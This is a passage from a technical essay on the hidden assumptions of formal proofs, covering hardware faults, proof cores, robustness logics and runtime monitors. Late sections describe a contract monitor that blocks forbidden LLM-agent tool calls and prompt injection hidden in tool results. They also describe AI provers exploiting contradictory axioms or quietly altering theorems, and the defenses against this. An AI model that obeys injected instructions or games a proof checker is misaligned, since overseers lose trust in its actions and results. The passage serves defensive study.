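seL4's assumption that no device misuses direct access to memory is hard to avoid, because network cards, disk controllers and GPUs routinely use such access for speed. If a device that can reach all of memory misbehaves, no guarantee about the kernel's later behavior survives.

The usual fix is an IOMMU, hardware that restricts each device to certain memory addresses. If it works, a misbehaving device can damage only the memory it is allowed to use, and guarantees about other memory still hold. The proof must then assume that the operating system sets these restrictions correctly and treats everything in the memory a device can use as untrusted. *Thunderclap* (Markettos et al., 2019) tested several widely used operating systems and found that a malicious device could get around their IOMMU protection, partly because the systems shared more memory with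 devices than necessary.

When one hardware assumption fails, it can cause another to fail. Hu and colleagues used bit flips in a GPU's own memory to gain read and write access to all of the host computer's memory, so a fault in the GPU's DRAM turned the GPU into a misbehaving device. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) also used Rowhammer on a GPU to gain privileges. Multiplying the probabilities of faulty memory and a hostile device as if they were independent would therefore underestimate the risk of both occurring. According to The Next Web, Nvidia currently advises enabling ECC and the IOMMU together and restricting untrusted programs.

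### Deliberate voltage and clock faults

At each tick of its clock, a processor stores the results of the calculations it started at the previous tick. The signals need time to settle first. If T is the time between ticks, t is the longest time a signal takes to pass through the circuit, and s is the short time for which it must then hold steady, the circuit works only when

t + s ≤ T

Lowering the voltage lengthens t, the time a signal takes to settle, and speeding up the clock shortens T, the clock period. If either change goes far enough, the processor stores a value that hasn't finished changing. This breaks the premise that the hardware has not been tampered with and is running within its operating conditions. Any result computed during the fault may be wrong, and a wrong result can defeat a security check or expose a cryptographic key. Data already in storage is unaffected unless the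 processor later overwrites it with a wrong value.

The attacker doesn't always need to touch the machine. Many processors let privileged software adjust voltage to save power. *Plundervolt* (Murdock et al., 2020) used such a control to corrupt calculations inside Intel's SGX enclaves, which are supposed to protect a program even from the operating system. SGX encrypted the enclave's memory and checked it for changes, but this didn't stop the attack because the faults occurred inside the processor, before the results reached memory.

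Intel's repair let computer makers disable the voltage control and let remote users check whether it was disabled. The enclave's guarantee now assumes that the machine has the updated firmware and that someone performs this check. It also assumes that attackers have no physical access to the machine. *VoltPillager* (Chen et al., 2021) showed that an attacker with such access could control the voltage by attaching inexpensive hardware to the motherboard.

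### Processors that compute wrong answers

Some processors compute wrong results even when no attacker is involved. A manufacturing defect or gradual wear can leave one core of a chip unable to perform a particular operation correctly, perhaps only with certain data or at certain temperatures. In silent data corruption, as engineers call it, the hardware reports no error and the program continues with the wrong result. Every proof about machine code relies on the premise that the processor executes each instruction as its manual specifies, and silent data corruption violates that premise.

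*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., 2021) reports a few defective cores per several thousand machines at Google. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit et al., 2021) reports hundreds of defective processors among hundreds of thousands of machines tested at Facebook. Both rates are around one in a thousand, though neither study could count defects that its tests missed. At that rate, the hardware premise is very probably true of any one machine, but a job that runs on 1,000 machines has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of using at least one defective machine.

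One of Facebook's processors calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, although it got 1.1⁵² right. The fault came to light when data went missing, because a program used such calculations to find file sizes and skipped any file whose size came out as 0. Google found cores that violated the rules for locks. Such a fault can let two programs change the same data at once, even if a proof shows that their code never does. Meta's report on training its Llama 3 model attributes six of 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days to silent data corruption, a count that can't include corruption nobody noticed.

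ECC memory doesn't help with these faults, because the value is already wrong when the core stores it. Running a calculation twice and comparing the results can help, if the two runs don't fail in the same way. Google found a core that consistently encrypted AES data incorrectly and reversed the error when it decrypted. A test that encrypted and decrypted on that core would pass, but decrypting the data on any other core would produce gibberish. The second run therefore has to use a different core. Since this roughly doubles the amount of computation, operators mostly rely on periodic tests, which detect a defective core only if they happen to reproduce the instruction, data and temperature that trigger the fault.

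## Finding which assumptions a proof depends on

Rowhammer undermines almost every guarantee about software, while a leak through the cache undermines only guarantees of secrecy. An engineer who wants to know which guarantees a failure affects has to know which assumptions each proof depends on. "Depends on" can mean that the existing proof uses the assumption, that every possible proof of the guarantee must use it, or that the assumption's failure may cause harm in the world. The owner of a system usually wants to know about the last of these. The same assumption can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others.

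Silva, Martins and Mendes (2026), in *ProofPulse*, give the example of a routine that computes the volume of a cylinder and assumes that the radius is not negative. The proof doesn't use this assumption, because the square of a negative number is positive. But if the assumption were deleted as unnecessary, a program could pass in a radius of −3 and get back a meaningless volume.

A proof can also depend on an assumption that some users may not need. The seL4 information-flow proof assumes that device interrupts are off. Murray and van Oorschot describe systems whose owners only want to keep programs' memory separate and don't mind a leak through interrupts. Leaving interrupts on is probably harmless for those owners, but the theorem then doesn't apply to their systems. When Murray and van Oorschot wrote in 2018, nobody had proved a version for memory alone, and it wasn't clear how much work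 that would take.

### Minimal sufficient sets

A set of assumptions is *sufficient* for a guarantee if every behavior of the model that satisfies all of them also satisfies the guarantee. It is a *minimal sufficient set* if removing any one assumption makes it insufficient. A guarantee can have several minimal sufficient sets, so an assumption can be essential to one and absent from another.

Ghassabani, Whalen and Gacek, in *Efficient Generation of All Minimal Inductive Validity Cores*, show this with a hypothetical aircraft switch that turns on another device when the plane descends below a set altitude. The switch has two altimeters, and a low reading from either one is enough. The property to prove is that the device comes on when both readings are low. There are two minimal sets, each containing the rule that interprets one of the altimeters plus the same shared logic. The paper distinguishes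 elements that belong to every minimal set, which any proof must use, from those that belong only to some. If no element belongs to every set, the design achieves the property in more than one way, as one would expect of a fault-tolerant system.

If the cooling vessel has a relief valve that can keep it below 100 °C unaided, the guarantee has two minimal sets of assumptions. One contains only the assumption that the valve works. The other contains the two assumptions behind the controller, that the ambient temperature is in range and that the pump starts promptly. The guarantee still holds if either the pump or the valve fails, but not if both do. An engineer might delete the valve assumption because the controller makes it unnecessary, then delete the pump assumption because the valve makes it unnecessary. Either deletion is reasonable alone, but together they leave the guarantee unsupported.

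### Dropping an assumption

The most direct test is to drop an assumption and search for a counterexample. For the vessel without a relief valve, the engineer drops the pump assumption, keeps everything else and uses a solver to search for a behavior in which the vessel reaches 100 °C. The solver soon finds one in which the sensor reads 80 °C when the vessel is at 82 °C, the pump takes ten seconds to start, and the vessel peaks at 102 °C. Dropping the ambient assumption also produces a counterexample, because the sensor no longer has to be accurate and may read 70 °C when the vessel is at 100 °C. Both assumptions are therefore necessary in this model.

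Every counterexample found this way violates the dropped assumption, because the original proof rules out counterexamples that satisfy all the assumptions. Replacing the assumption with its negation would therefore produce the same counterexamples. The negation can also be used to test whether the assumption is redundant. If no behavior satisfies both the negation and the remaining assumptions, the assumption follows from the rest. For example, "the pump starts within 5 seconds" is redundant if the list already says that the mains supply is on and that the pump starts within 4 seconds whenever the supply is on.

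Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016), in *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*, turn the test into a simple procedure. It tries to prove the property without each item in turn and permanently removes the item if the proof succeeds. The remaining set is minimal, because an item that was needed when more of the others were present is still needed after some of them are removed. The procedure finds only one minimal set, which can depend on the order of removal, and does not show whether others exist.

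It is also slow, because it needs a new proof attempt for every item. Some attempts may never finish, and a failed attempt isn't a counterexample, because the tool may have missed a proof. Ghassabani and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set is minimal is as hard as model checking, so for many kinds of system no algorithm can always decide whether a set is minimal.

### Reading the answer off a finished proof

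A faster approach starts with a proof that has already succeeded. To show that a guarantee follows from a list of assumptions, an automatic solver typically adds the negation of the guarantee to the list and looks for a contradiction. If the engineer has labeled each assumption, the solver can report which ones it used to reach the contradiction, a set called an *unsatisfiable core*. Every assumption outside the core is unnecessary. An assumption inside it may be unnecessary too, because solvers don't always return the smallest core, or because another core exists without it.

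Silva and colleagues' tool, ProofPulse, applies this to programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. It distinguishes assumptions that help prove a program's main guarantee from those that support only side checks and those that support nothing. The team tested it on AI-written programs from a set of 252 that people had already labeled. After reducing its cores, the tool found a use for the preconditions in 63 cases, and the annotators had called them required in all 63. It found no use for them in 104 cases, and the annotators agreed in 98. The tool is known to report conditions that begin "for all" as unused even when the proof needs them, which may explain some of the other six. Wrongly reporting a condition as unused is more dangerous than the opposite error, because someone may then delete a necessary condition.

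Systems that run over time need more work, because their proofs use induction and usually depend on extra lemmas. An assumption that seems irrelevant to the guarantee may support one of those lemmas. Ghassabani and colleagues therefore define an *inductive validity core*. They write the model's rule for moving from one state to the next as a list of conditions joined by "and". An inductive validity core is any part of that list that is still enough to prove the property. Their fast algorithm has three steps:

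1. Find the smallest number of consecutive time steps that the induction has to consider.
2. Discard every lemma that neither the property nor a needed lemma depends on.
3. Ask the solver which conditions in the model the remaining argument uses.

In their example, a program combines each input with its previous output, takes the absolute value of the result and adds that to a running total. The total never goes negative no matter how the program combines the two values, so the minimal core leaves out the combining step. Tracing which parts of the program feed into the total would have kept that step.

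Ghassabani and colleagues tested the algorithm on 476 models with true properties. With the solver Z3, it added an average of 17% to the original proof time. Its cores were on average 21% larger than guaranteed minimal ones, and 725% larger in the worst case. Trying to remove the remaining items one at a time guaranteed a minimal core, but added about 32 times the original proof time. The fast version is good enough for most purposes, though the slower one might be worth running before spending money on checking every listed item.

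Their later algorithm finds all the minimal sets. It records every combination it tests, so it can skip any set that contains a working set and any subset of a set that fails. For the altitude switch, whose model has eight parts, it tested six combinations instead of all 256. Of 475 models, 394 had only one minimal set. For 12 of the others, the algorithm found a smaller set than the earlier method had, in one case with 5 elements instead of 30. Most of these models were small, so the figures are weak evidence about large safety systems, which engineers often build with redundant protections.

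### Proofs that succeed too easily

A core can also be suspiciously small. Suppose the vessel's specification includes the rule "whenever the reading reaches 80 °C, the controller sends the command", but the sensor in the model can't read above 75 °C. A model checker will pass the rule even if the controller never sends a command. The proof is vacuous because the rule's condition never arises.

Beer and colleagues developed an automatic check for such proofs in the 1990s, and Kupferman and Vardi later extended it to more kinds of temporal property. A property holds vacuously if some part of it makes no difference to whether it holds. To test this, the tool replaces a part with whatever makes the property hardest to satisfy, then checks the property again. Here it would replace "the controller sends the command" with "false", which turns the rule into "the reading never reaches 80 °C". The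 new rule also holds, so the original proof showed nothing about the controller. Ghassabani and colleagues point out that a property can pass this test and still not depend on large parts of the model, which suggests that either the model has a mistake or the property is weaker than its author meant. An inductive validity core shows which parts the property doesn't depend on by leaving them out.

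Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything follows from a contradiction. In one of Silva and colleagues' examples, Dafny accepts a proof that 2 equals 3 because the program has a precondition that nothing can satisfy. The core contains only that precondition and none of the program's code. *Checking Specifications*, the documentation for Certora's tool for verifying financial programs on blockchains, describes an automatic test for this problem. The tool adds the claim "false" to the end of each rule, and if the rule still passes, no input reaches that point. Certora notes that real contradictions often come from combinations of requirements that look harmless individually.

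Experts miss such contradictions too. In 1999 John Rushby, a leading researcher in formal verification, published a machine-checked theory of systems whose computers coordinate by synchronized clocks. One of its axioms limits how fast a working clock C can drift. For any two moments t₁ and t₂,

(1 − ρ)(t₁ − t₂) ≤ C(t₁) − C(t₂) ≤ (1 + ρ)(t₁ − t₂)

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. Let ρ be 0.1. If t₁ is ten seconds after t₂, the clock must advance by between 9 and 11 seconds, which is sensible. But the axiom also applies when t₁ is ten seconds before t₂. The change must then be at least −9 and at most −11, and no such number exists.

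*A Note on Inconsistent Axioms in Rushby's Systematic Formal Verification* (Pike, 2005) reports this and other contradictions. The referees of Rushby's paper had missed them, as had the researchers who cited it, including Pike. *Modeling Time-Triggered Protocols and Verifying Their Real-Time Schedules* (Pike, 2007) explains how Pike found them. While extending the theory, Pike worried that the new axioms might contradict the old ones and tried to construct an example that satisfied them all. None existed, because three of Rushby's four assumptions about the system were already inconsistent. Rushby's own proofs didn't rely on the contradictions, and Pike repaired the axioms fairly easily. But Rushby had meant others to reuse the theory, and someone less expert could have proved false results with it.

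Pike recommends including such an example with every formal verification. For the vessel, the example can be a history in which the ambient temperature is 20 °C, the readings are exact and the pump starts after two seconds. This history satisfies every assumption, so the assumptions can't contradict each other. This is a weak check, since assumptions that held only at exactly 20 °C would also pass it.

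### What an axiom report shows

Proof assistants offer another way to audit assumptions. Lean records which axioms each proof depends on, and a user can print the list with a single command. For an ordinary mathematical theorem, the list contains at most three standard axioms, including a version of the axiom of choice, so any others deserve attention. For example, contributors to Lean Zulip (2025), the language's discussion forum, explain that the list reveals whether a proof used native_decide, a shortcut that settles a calculation by running compiled code. The reader then has to trust much more than Lean's small proof checker. Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, doesn't allow the shortcut. Any new axioms the proof uses also appear on the list, but Lean can't check that they are consistent, so it would have accepted the axioms for Rushby's clocks.

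The report covers only axioms, and engineers usually write assumptions in other ways. Suppose someone proves in Lean that the vessel stays below 100 °C. If the assumption that the pump starts within 5 seconds is an axiom, the report lists it. More likely it is a condition of the theorem, so the report omits it, although anyone who reads the theorem will see it. An engineer would probably put the limit on heating in a definition, by defining a vessel as something whose temperature rises by at most 2 °C per second, and then state the theorem for every "vessel". Neither the report nor the theorem's statement then shows the limit. Both would look the same if the definition said 1 °C. The statement would also look the same at 20 °C, although the theorem would then be false.

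This matters less in pure mathematics. Anthropic announced that Claude had written a complete, 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof uses only the three standard axioms, and a program called comparator confirmed that it proves the theorem as stated in Mathlib. A reader needs little more than this, because the statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, whose definitions many people have examined. A theorem about a vessel or a processor, however, relies on definitions that somebody wrote for that project. A tool can list them, as the Rocq command did for the xv6 project, but a person still has to notice that one of the numbers is a claim about a physical object.

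### Premises inside the model

The vessel's heating limit isn't on any list of assumptions, yet the guarantee fails if the vessel heats at twice that rate. A proof core can reveal this dependence if the engineer has made the limit a separate item. Ghassabani and colleagues' method tests one equation at a time. If the heating limit has its own equation, dropping that equation gives a counterexample. But if the limit is part of a larger equation that also describes how the vessel cools, the method can only keep or drop the whole equation. Their tool also lets users name the items to test and automatically keeps the rest. This is convenient for bookkeeping equations, but the tool never tests a premise that nobody named.

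Such a premise can also undo redundancy. If the designers sized the relief valve on the assumption that the vessel heats at no more than 2 °C per second, that assumption belongs to both minimal sets, and both protections may fail if it is wrong.

Murray and van Oorschot describe two real premises of this kind, both in models of ARM processors. In one, the premise concerns instructions that, according to ARM's manual, sometimes produce an "UNKNOWN" value, which can vary over time and between chips. The formal model that Khakpour and colleagues used for their isolation proofs represents every such value by one unspecified constant. One could therefore almost certainly prove in the model that an instruction always produces the same unknown value, which is false of real chips. A more faithful model would have let the value vary freely.

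Murray and van Oorschot still think the isolation proofs are useful. The manual also forbids unknown values from revealing information that a program couldn't otherwise get, so treating them as fixed probably hides no leak. This judgment covers only one property and depends on a reading of the manual, which was somewhat ambiguous about a related category of "UNPREDICTABLE" behavior. The model's developers had compared it extensively with real processors, but such tests are of limited use where the manual lets manufacturers choose different behavior.

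The other premise was false in a way that mattered. In November 2012, after 3.5 person-years of work, the seL4 team finished proving that the kernel prevents unwanted flows of information. They warned that the proof could miss a channel through any part of the processor that the kernel never reads, and imagined this happening after a careless port to a new chip with extra registers. Within a month, Anna Lyons found such a channel on the ARMv6 platform they had used for the proof.

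ARM processors have a pair of instructions that programs use to build locks. The first reads a memory location and sets a marker in the processor, and the second writes to memory only if the marker is still set. The seL4 kernel didn't clear the marker when it switched from one program to another. A program could conceivably set the marker or leave it unset, and the next program could learn which by trying the second instruction. That would pass one bit between programs that seL4 was supposed to isolate from each other. The kernel never used the marker, so the team's hardware model didn't include it.

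Dropping assumptions could not have exposed this channel, because the model contained nothing about the marker. The seL4 researchers instead turned to the more detailed ARM model that Khakpour and colleagues were also using, and set out to prove that a kernel that clears certain parts of the processor leaves no other channel. Such a proof gets stuck on any part the researchers have forgotten, as long as the model includes it. Murray and van Oorschot note that a careful reader of the model might also have found every part, but the proof gave more confidence that nothing was missing.

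### Proofs too long to read

Lean's axiom report works on proofs of any length, so nobody has to read 13 million lines of Lean to find out which axioms a proof uses. People still have to review other parts, such as definitions and models, and *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that AI has weakened the usual safeguards on these. When verification took years, readers assumed that researchers wouldn't risk their reputations on a trivial theorem, and others examined the work closely. Keles guesses that AI has since increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold. Few of the theorems about this software will get the attention that seL4's did.

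Murray and van Oorschot argue that much of the value of an interactive proof comes from forcing a person to examine every part of the model, which can reveal problems that the proof itself would miss. The seL4 team's warning about unread registers probably came from that effort. Someone who asks an AI system for a proof may never look at the model, and no report can replace that examination.

Inconsistent assumptions are also more dangerous when an AI system writes the proof. Rushby's contradictions did no harm in his own proofs because he was reasoning about clocks as he understood them. An AI system that searches for any proof Lean will accept may well find a contradiction and use it. Pike's remedy suits this situation because "some vessel satisfies all these assumptions" can be stated as a theorem, which the same system can be told to prove and Lean can check.

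AI could also make it practical to retry a proof with each assumption removed in turn, which would once have taken a research team months. The largest proofs would still need a lot of compute, since the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took about six billion tokens of model output. If an AI system fails to find a proof without an assumption, that is weak evidence that the assumption is necessary, so an engineer should also ask for a counterexample in which the other assumptions hold but the guarantee fails.

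The remaining risk is that the AI system changes the theorem. For proofs that may be dishonest, Lean's reference manual recommends using the comparator tool together with independent proof checkers. Contributors to Lean Zulip have proposed publishing a short "challenge file" for each open problem that fixes the exact statement, so that any alteration or extra axiom shows up. If an engineer wrote such a file for the cooling vessel, the AI system could not weaken the definition unnoticed. But if the engineer enters a heating rate of 2 °C per second and the real vessel heats at 4 °C per second, the proof will still pass all these checks.

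## What happens when an assumption is partly violated

An assumption can be violated by a wide margin, as when a vessel heats at twice the assumed rate, or by a small one, as when a pump takes six seconds to start on a cold morning instead of the assumed five. An ordinary contract treats both the same way. As *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2019) points out, a single failure of the assumption satisfies the contract, even if the guarantee fails too. So if the pump ever takes 5.1 seconds to start, the controller can ignore every later reading and still meet its contract. Murray and van Oorschot call proofs an especially brittle form of assurance because they rest on rigid assumptions like this one.

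The vessel's temperature changes much less abruptly. It peaks at no more than 80 + e + 2d °C, where e is the sensor's error in °C and d is the pump's delay in seconds. At the contract's limits of 3 °C and 5 seconds, the peak is at most 93 °C, which leaves a margin of 7 °C. Each extra second of delay adds up to 2 °C, so with the same sensor error the peak stays below 100 °C as long as the delay is under 8.5 seconds. A six-second delay gives a peak of up to 95 °C, and a ten-second delay up to 103 °C. This calculation can't be made from the contract alone, because it requires knowing that the controller sends its command at 80 °C whatever the pump does.

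A frozen sensor is much worse. Suppose the reading sticks at 60 °C when the vessel is at 60 °C. The error starts at zero and stays within the permitted 3 °C for a second and a half. But the reading never reaches 80 °C, so the controller never sends its command, and the vessel can reach 100 °C twenty seconds after the sensor froze. Extra margin would only delay this, because the error keeps growing.

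A system degrades gracefully if small violations of its assumptions lead to only small violations of its guarantee. Making this precise requires defining "small", and researchers have proposed several definitions.

### How much, and how often

Signal temporal logic describes quantities that vary over time, with statements such as "the temperature always stays below 100 °C". Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas, and later Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler, developed a way to give each history a number, its *robustness*, as well as a verdict of true or false. For a simple comparison, the robustness is the distance from the limit. "Always" takes the lowest value over time, and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two values, and "or" takes the higher. A positive number means the statement holds. If the vessel peaks at 93 °C, the robustness is 7, and if it peaks at 103 °C, the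 robustness is −3.

This measure gives absurd results for a whole contract. "If A, then G" means "not A, or G", so its robustness is the higher of −ρ(A) and ρ(G), where ρ stands for robustness. Suppose the pump takes 20 seconds, and the vessel peaks at 123 °C. Then ρ(A) is 5 − 20 = −15 and ρ(G) is 100 − 123 = −23, so the contract has a robustness of +15. The later the pump starts, the more robustly the system satisfies its contract. An engineer should therefore measure the assumption and the guarantee separately and look for a bound that connects them. For the vessel, with a sensor error of 3 °C and all other assumptions true, the bound is

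ρ(G) ≥ 7 + 2ρ(A)

The 7 is the spare temperature at the contract's limit, and the 2 is the number of degrees that each second of delay costs.

Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, measure how often a condition fails instead of by how much. They keep the formulas of ordinary temporal logic but replace true and false with five values. For "the pump always starts on time", these are:

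| Value | What the pump does over an endless run |
|---|---|
| 1111 | It is always on time |
| 0111 | It is late only finitely many times |
| 0011 | It is late infinitely often and on time infinitely often |
| 0001 | It is on time at least once, but only finitely many times |
| 0000 | It is never on time |

An implication is fully true if the guarantee's value is at least as high as the assumption's. Otherwise, it takes the guarantee's value. If the pump is late three times and then always on time, the assumption has the value 0111, so a vessel that fully satisfies the contract can exceed 100 °C only finitely many times. Under ordinary implication, it could overheat forever. Tabuada and Neider showed that checking a system takes time exponential in the number of subformulas, and that building one automatically takes doubly exponential time. These bounds are roughly the same as the worst case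 for ordinary temporal logic. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) extends the idea to contracts such as "if the environment behaves with probability at least 0.9, the guarantee holds with probability at least 0.95".

The five values suit guarantees that a system can break and then recover from, such as prompt delivery of messages. They suit the vessel less well, because "finitely many times" could mean a thousand times, and overheating even once might burst the vessel.

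Roderick Bloem and colleagues count failures directly. In work from 2009 on synthesis, which means generating a controller automatically from its specification, they looked for the controller with the lowest ratio of system failures to environment failures. Roughly, a controller is k-robust if

system failures ≤ k × environment failures + a constant

Suppose one controller returns to normal after a late pump start, while another locks up until someone restarts it. The first causes at most one overheating per late start, so k is 1. The second can overheat the vessel any number of times after a single late start, so no k is large enough. Both controllers satisfy the original contract. Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu (2014) looked for controllers that keep all their guarantees through occasional violations of the assumptions. Tolerating more failures of one assumption can mean tolerating fewer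 of another, so their method lists the best available trade-offs for the designer to choose from.

### Weaker guarantees for worse conditions

An engineer can also get graceful degradation from ordinary contracts by writing several of them. With readings accurate to within 3 °C, the vessel could have these three:

| If the pump starts within | The vessel stays below | Calculated peak |
|---|---|---|
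| 5 seconds | 95 °C | 93 °C |
| 8 seconds | 100 °C | 99 °C |
| 18 seconds | 120 °C | 119 °C |

The last might matter if the vessel's seals fail at 120 °C. Two saturated contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) combine into (A₁ ∪ A₂, G₁ ∩ G₂), so the environment has to satisfy only one of the assumptions. The component must meet both guarantees, but a saturated guarantee holds automatically when its assumption is false. This method needs no new logic, but someone has to think of each tier in advance and prove it separately.

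A computer can help to find where the last tier should end. Monir, Ait Si and colleagues (2025), in *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, define a component's *resilience* as the largest disturbance under which it still meets its specification:

resilience = sup {ε ≥ 0 : every run with disturbances of size at most ε meets the specification}

If the component fails even without a disturbance, its resilience is zero. Robustness in signal temporal logic measures how close one recorded run came to a violation, while resilience covers every run the component's dynamics allow.

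For example, two neighboring vessels might each have a target temperature. Every minute, half of the first vessel's deviation from its target disappears, but it picks up a fifth of the second vessel's deviation. The first vessel has to stay within 1 °C of its target. Even if it starts 1 °C off, it can absorb 0.5 °C a minute from its neighbor, so its resilience is 0.5. Its contract therefore only needs to assume that the second vessel stays within 2.5 °C of its own target. If the second vessel's specification allowed 4 °C, Monir and colleagues' algorithm would tighten it to 2.5 °C, calculate that vessel's resilience under the new limit, and check whether the first vessel disturbs it too much. The algorithm repeats this until the limits stop changing. If it stops, both contracts are correct, and their assumptions are the weakest that a single limit on the size of the disturbance can express.

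Resilience-based contracts accept as many environments as possible, but they leave no margin. The cooling vessel tolerates a late pump only because its engineer set the limit at 5 seconds when 8.5 would have been safe. A resilience-based contract would set the limit at 8.5 seconds, and any further delay could break the guarantee.

### Checking assumptions while the system runs

A safety margin works even if nobody notices the violation. If a system can detect the violation, it may also be able to respond.

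ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, generates monitors from a verified model. A monitor takes two successive measurements and checks whether the model allows the system to get from the first to the second. A proof connects the monitor to the model, so the safety result carries over to the real system as long as the check passes and the measurements are correct. Other monitors check the controller's decisions, including whether a decision will stay safe until the next check despite a limited disturbance.

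A monitor like this could detect when the vessel exceeds its heating limit, which neither component's contract mentions. Each reading can be off by 2 °C, so over t seconds the readings can rise by up to 2t + 4 degrees without contradicting the model. If the vessel actually heats at 4 °C per second, they rise by at least 4t − 4 degrees. This exceeds 2t + 4 only after four seconds, so the monitor may not detect the violation until the vessel has gained 16 °C. If the vessel heats this fast from 20 °C, the monitor detects it before 40 °C, and the controller can send its command at 70 °C instead of 80 °C, which limits the peak to 92 °C. But if the heating rate doubles at 78 °C, the monitor may not detect the change until 94 °C. The controller will have sent its command by then, and the vessel can still reach 102 °C.

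The same monitor would miss the frozen sensor. The model limits how fast the vessel can heat but doesn't require it to heat at all, so a constant reading is consistent with the model.

| Violation | What reveals it | Time left before 100 °C | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump is late | A timer that starts with the command | 3.5 seconds | Cut power to the heater |
| The vessel heats at 4 °C per second from the start | Readings over more than four seconds | About 16 seconds | Send the command earlier |
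| The sensor freezes at 60 °C | A second sensor | About 17 seconds | Use the second sensor and shut down |

A monitor is useful only if the violation is observable, the warning leaves enough time to act, and a safe fallback exists. The available fallback depends on the system, since a vessel can shut down safely but an aircraft in flight can't. Nuclear plants, for example, formalize such checks with surveillance tests and required actions. For assumptions that change over years, such as how people use a product, planners look for signposts, or early signs that an assumption is becoming false.

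The *simplex* architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, provides the fallback in advance. A complex, unverified controller normally runs the system, while a simple, verified one stands by. A decision module switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. Suppose a learned controller delays cooling to save energy, and the module checks the sensor once a second. If a reading is just under 86 °C, the vessel may be at almost 88 °C. It can heat to almost 90 °C before the next check and to almost 100 °C while the pump starts. The module therefore has to switch at the first reading of 86 °C or more. If it checked every three seconds, it would have to switch at 82 °C.

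Simplex removes the assumption that the learned controller works correctly. It still relies on the assumptions that both controllers share, so a frozen sensor or a broken pump would make it fail.

Large systems have too many assumptions to monitor them all. Graebener and colleagues extended Pacti to record which conditions in the components' contracts it used to derive each system guarantee. If an engineer finds in a log that a guarantee failed, they can limit the search to those conditions. A component isn't at fault if its assumption was false, so the engineer next checks whatever should have made that assumption true. The method can't find a fault that hasn't yet affected a system guarantee, such as a failed controller when a relief valve still keeps the pressure safe.

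### Monitoring language-model agents

The distinction between a failed assumption and a broken guarantee also matters for AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as databases and payment systems. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a program that checks each tool call against contracts before the tool runs. An assumption can mention only things the agent doesn't control, such as tool results, user input and permissions. For example, a contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorization data, and guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit.

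ContrAgent reuses the verdicts IDLE, FAIL and ACTIVE but adapts them to a session that is still running. A contract is IDLE once its assumption can no longer be met. It is FAIL if the guarantee can no longer be met but the assumption still can. Otherwise it is ACTIVE, which can mean that the agent still has something to do. For example, an agent that must confirm every refund hasn't broken its guarantee until the session ends without a confirmation. Similarly, if an assumption depends on later events, fault can't be decided until the session ends.

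ContrAgent intervenes when a contract is IDLE. It can withhold a tool result that violates an assumption, but it can't undo what the tool has already done. When the agent proposes a forbidden call, ContrAgent can block it, suggest a safe alternative or refer it to a person.

IDLE takes precedence over FAIL, so these verdicts can leave a broken guarantee unreported. If the policy service fails and the agent then issues a huge refund, a review of the finished session under that contract will report only the failed assumption. The operator needs another contract that limits refunds even when the service is down. One of Xiao and colleagues' examples would work because it has no assumption. It requires approval before any refund and sets a limit of $42, so ContrAgent blocks a proposed refund of $50.

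On simulated customer-service tasks with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system correctly blocked 98% of forbidden tasks with ContrAgent, up from 32% without it. The agent still completed 90% of permitted tasks, compared with 91% without supervision. When a second language model judged every call instead, the system also blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, but the agent completed only 24% of permitted ones. In recorded attacks that hid instructions in emails and other tool results, ContrAgent reduced the success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, so it had nothing to check. The benchmarks measured whether ContrAgent blocked or flagged the right behavior, so they provide little evidence of how reliably it distinguishes a failed assumption from a broken guarantee.

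### seL4 with interrupts switched on

Sometimes a system violates an assumption in a way that hardly matters to its owner, but nobody has proved the weaker guarantee that the owner needs. In 2013 Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, listed four things that the kernel's information-flow theorem requires of the system's initial configuration:

- The kernel's internal invariants hold.
- The access policy is well formed and matches the configuration.
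- All interrupts except the timer's are disabled.
- No partition can destroy a channel that connects it to another.

The theorem applies only if all four conditions hold. If the owner lets one partition receive one device's interrupts, the theorem no longer rules out leaks through memory, registers or anything else, even if the interrupt itself reveals only that a device was active. The kernel's proofs of functional correctness and integrity don't depend on the interrupt condition, so those guarantees still hold.

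The condition is easy to meet, because the program that sets up the system never gives a partition permission to receive interrupts. The system must then poll devices, which Murray and colleagues describe as normal for high-assurance systems. But the owners of the Cross Domain Desktop Compositor, Murray and van Oorschot's example, need only a weaker guarantee, because trusted developers wrote every component and the concern is accidental leaks. They could use a theorem that, with interrupts on, nothing leaks except through interrupts. Murray and van Oorschot expected a proof of this theorem to reuse parts of the existing proof, though they weren't certain that the theorem was provable.

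For the original theorem, the team spent about 23 person-months just removing ambiguity from the kernel's specification. A weaker version could build on that, but changing a large proof can take a lot of work. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) reports that adding information about memory accesses to seL4's abstract model caused more than 685 breakages in existing proofs, beyond those the team had already fixed. That project aims for a stronger theorem that covers timing, so it is only a rough guide to the work a weaker version would need. Another recent project extended the security proofs to 64-bit Arm processors and needed new techniques for registers that keep their contents when the kernel switches programs (Barry, 2026). AI-written proofs may greatly reduce the work of proving variants of a theorem, and a version for systems with interrupts would be a good test of this.

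Users of WireGuard, a program for private network connections, faced a similar choice. Benjamin Dowling and Kenneth Paterson proved the security of a modified protocol with one extra message. Relying on their proof means accepting the extra message, because the proof doesn't establish whether the original protocol is secure. Murray and van Oorschot doubt that a large proof loses all its value when one of its many assumptions fails, but they know of no way to measure how much value remains.

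### When a margin is worth its cost

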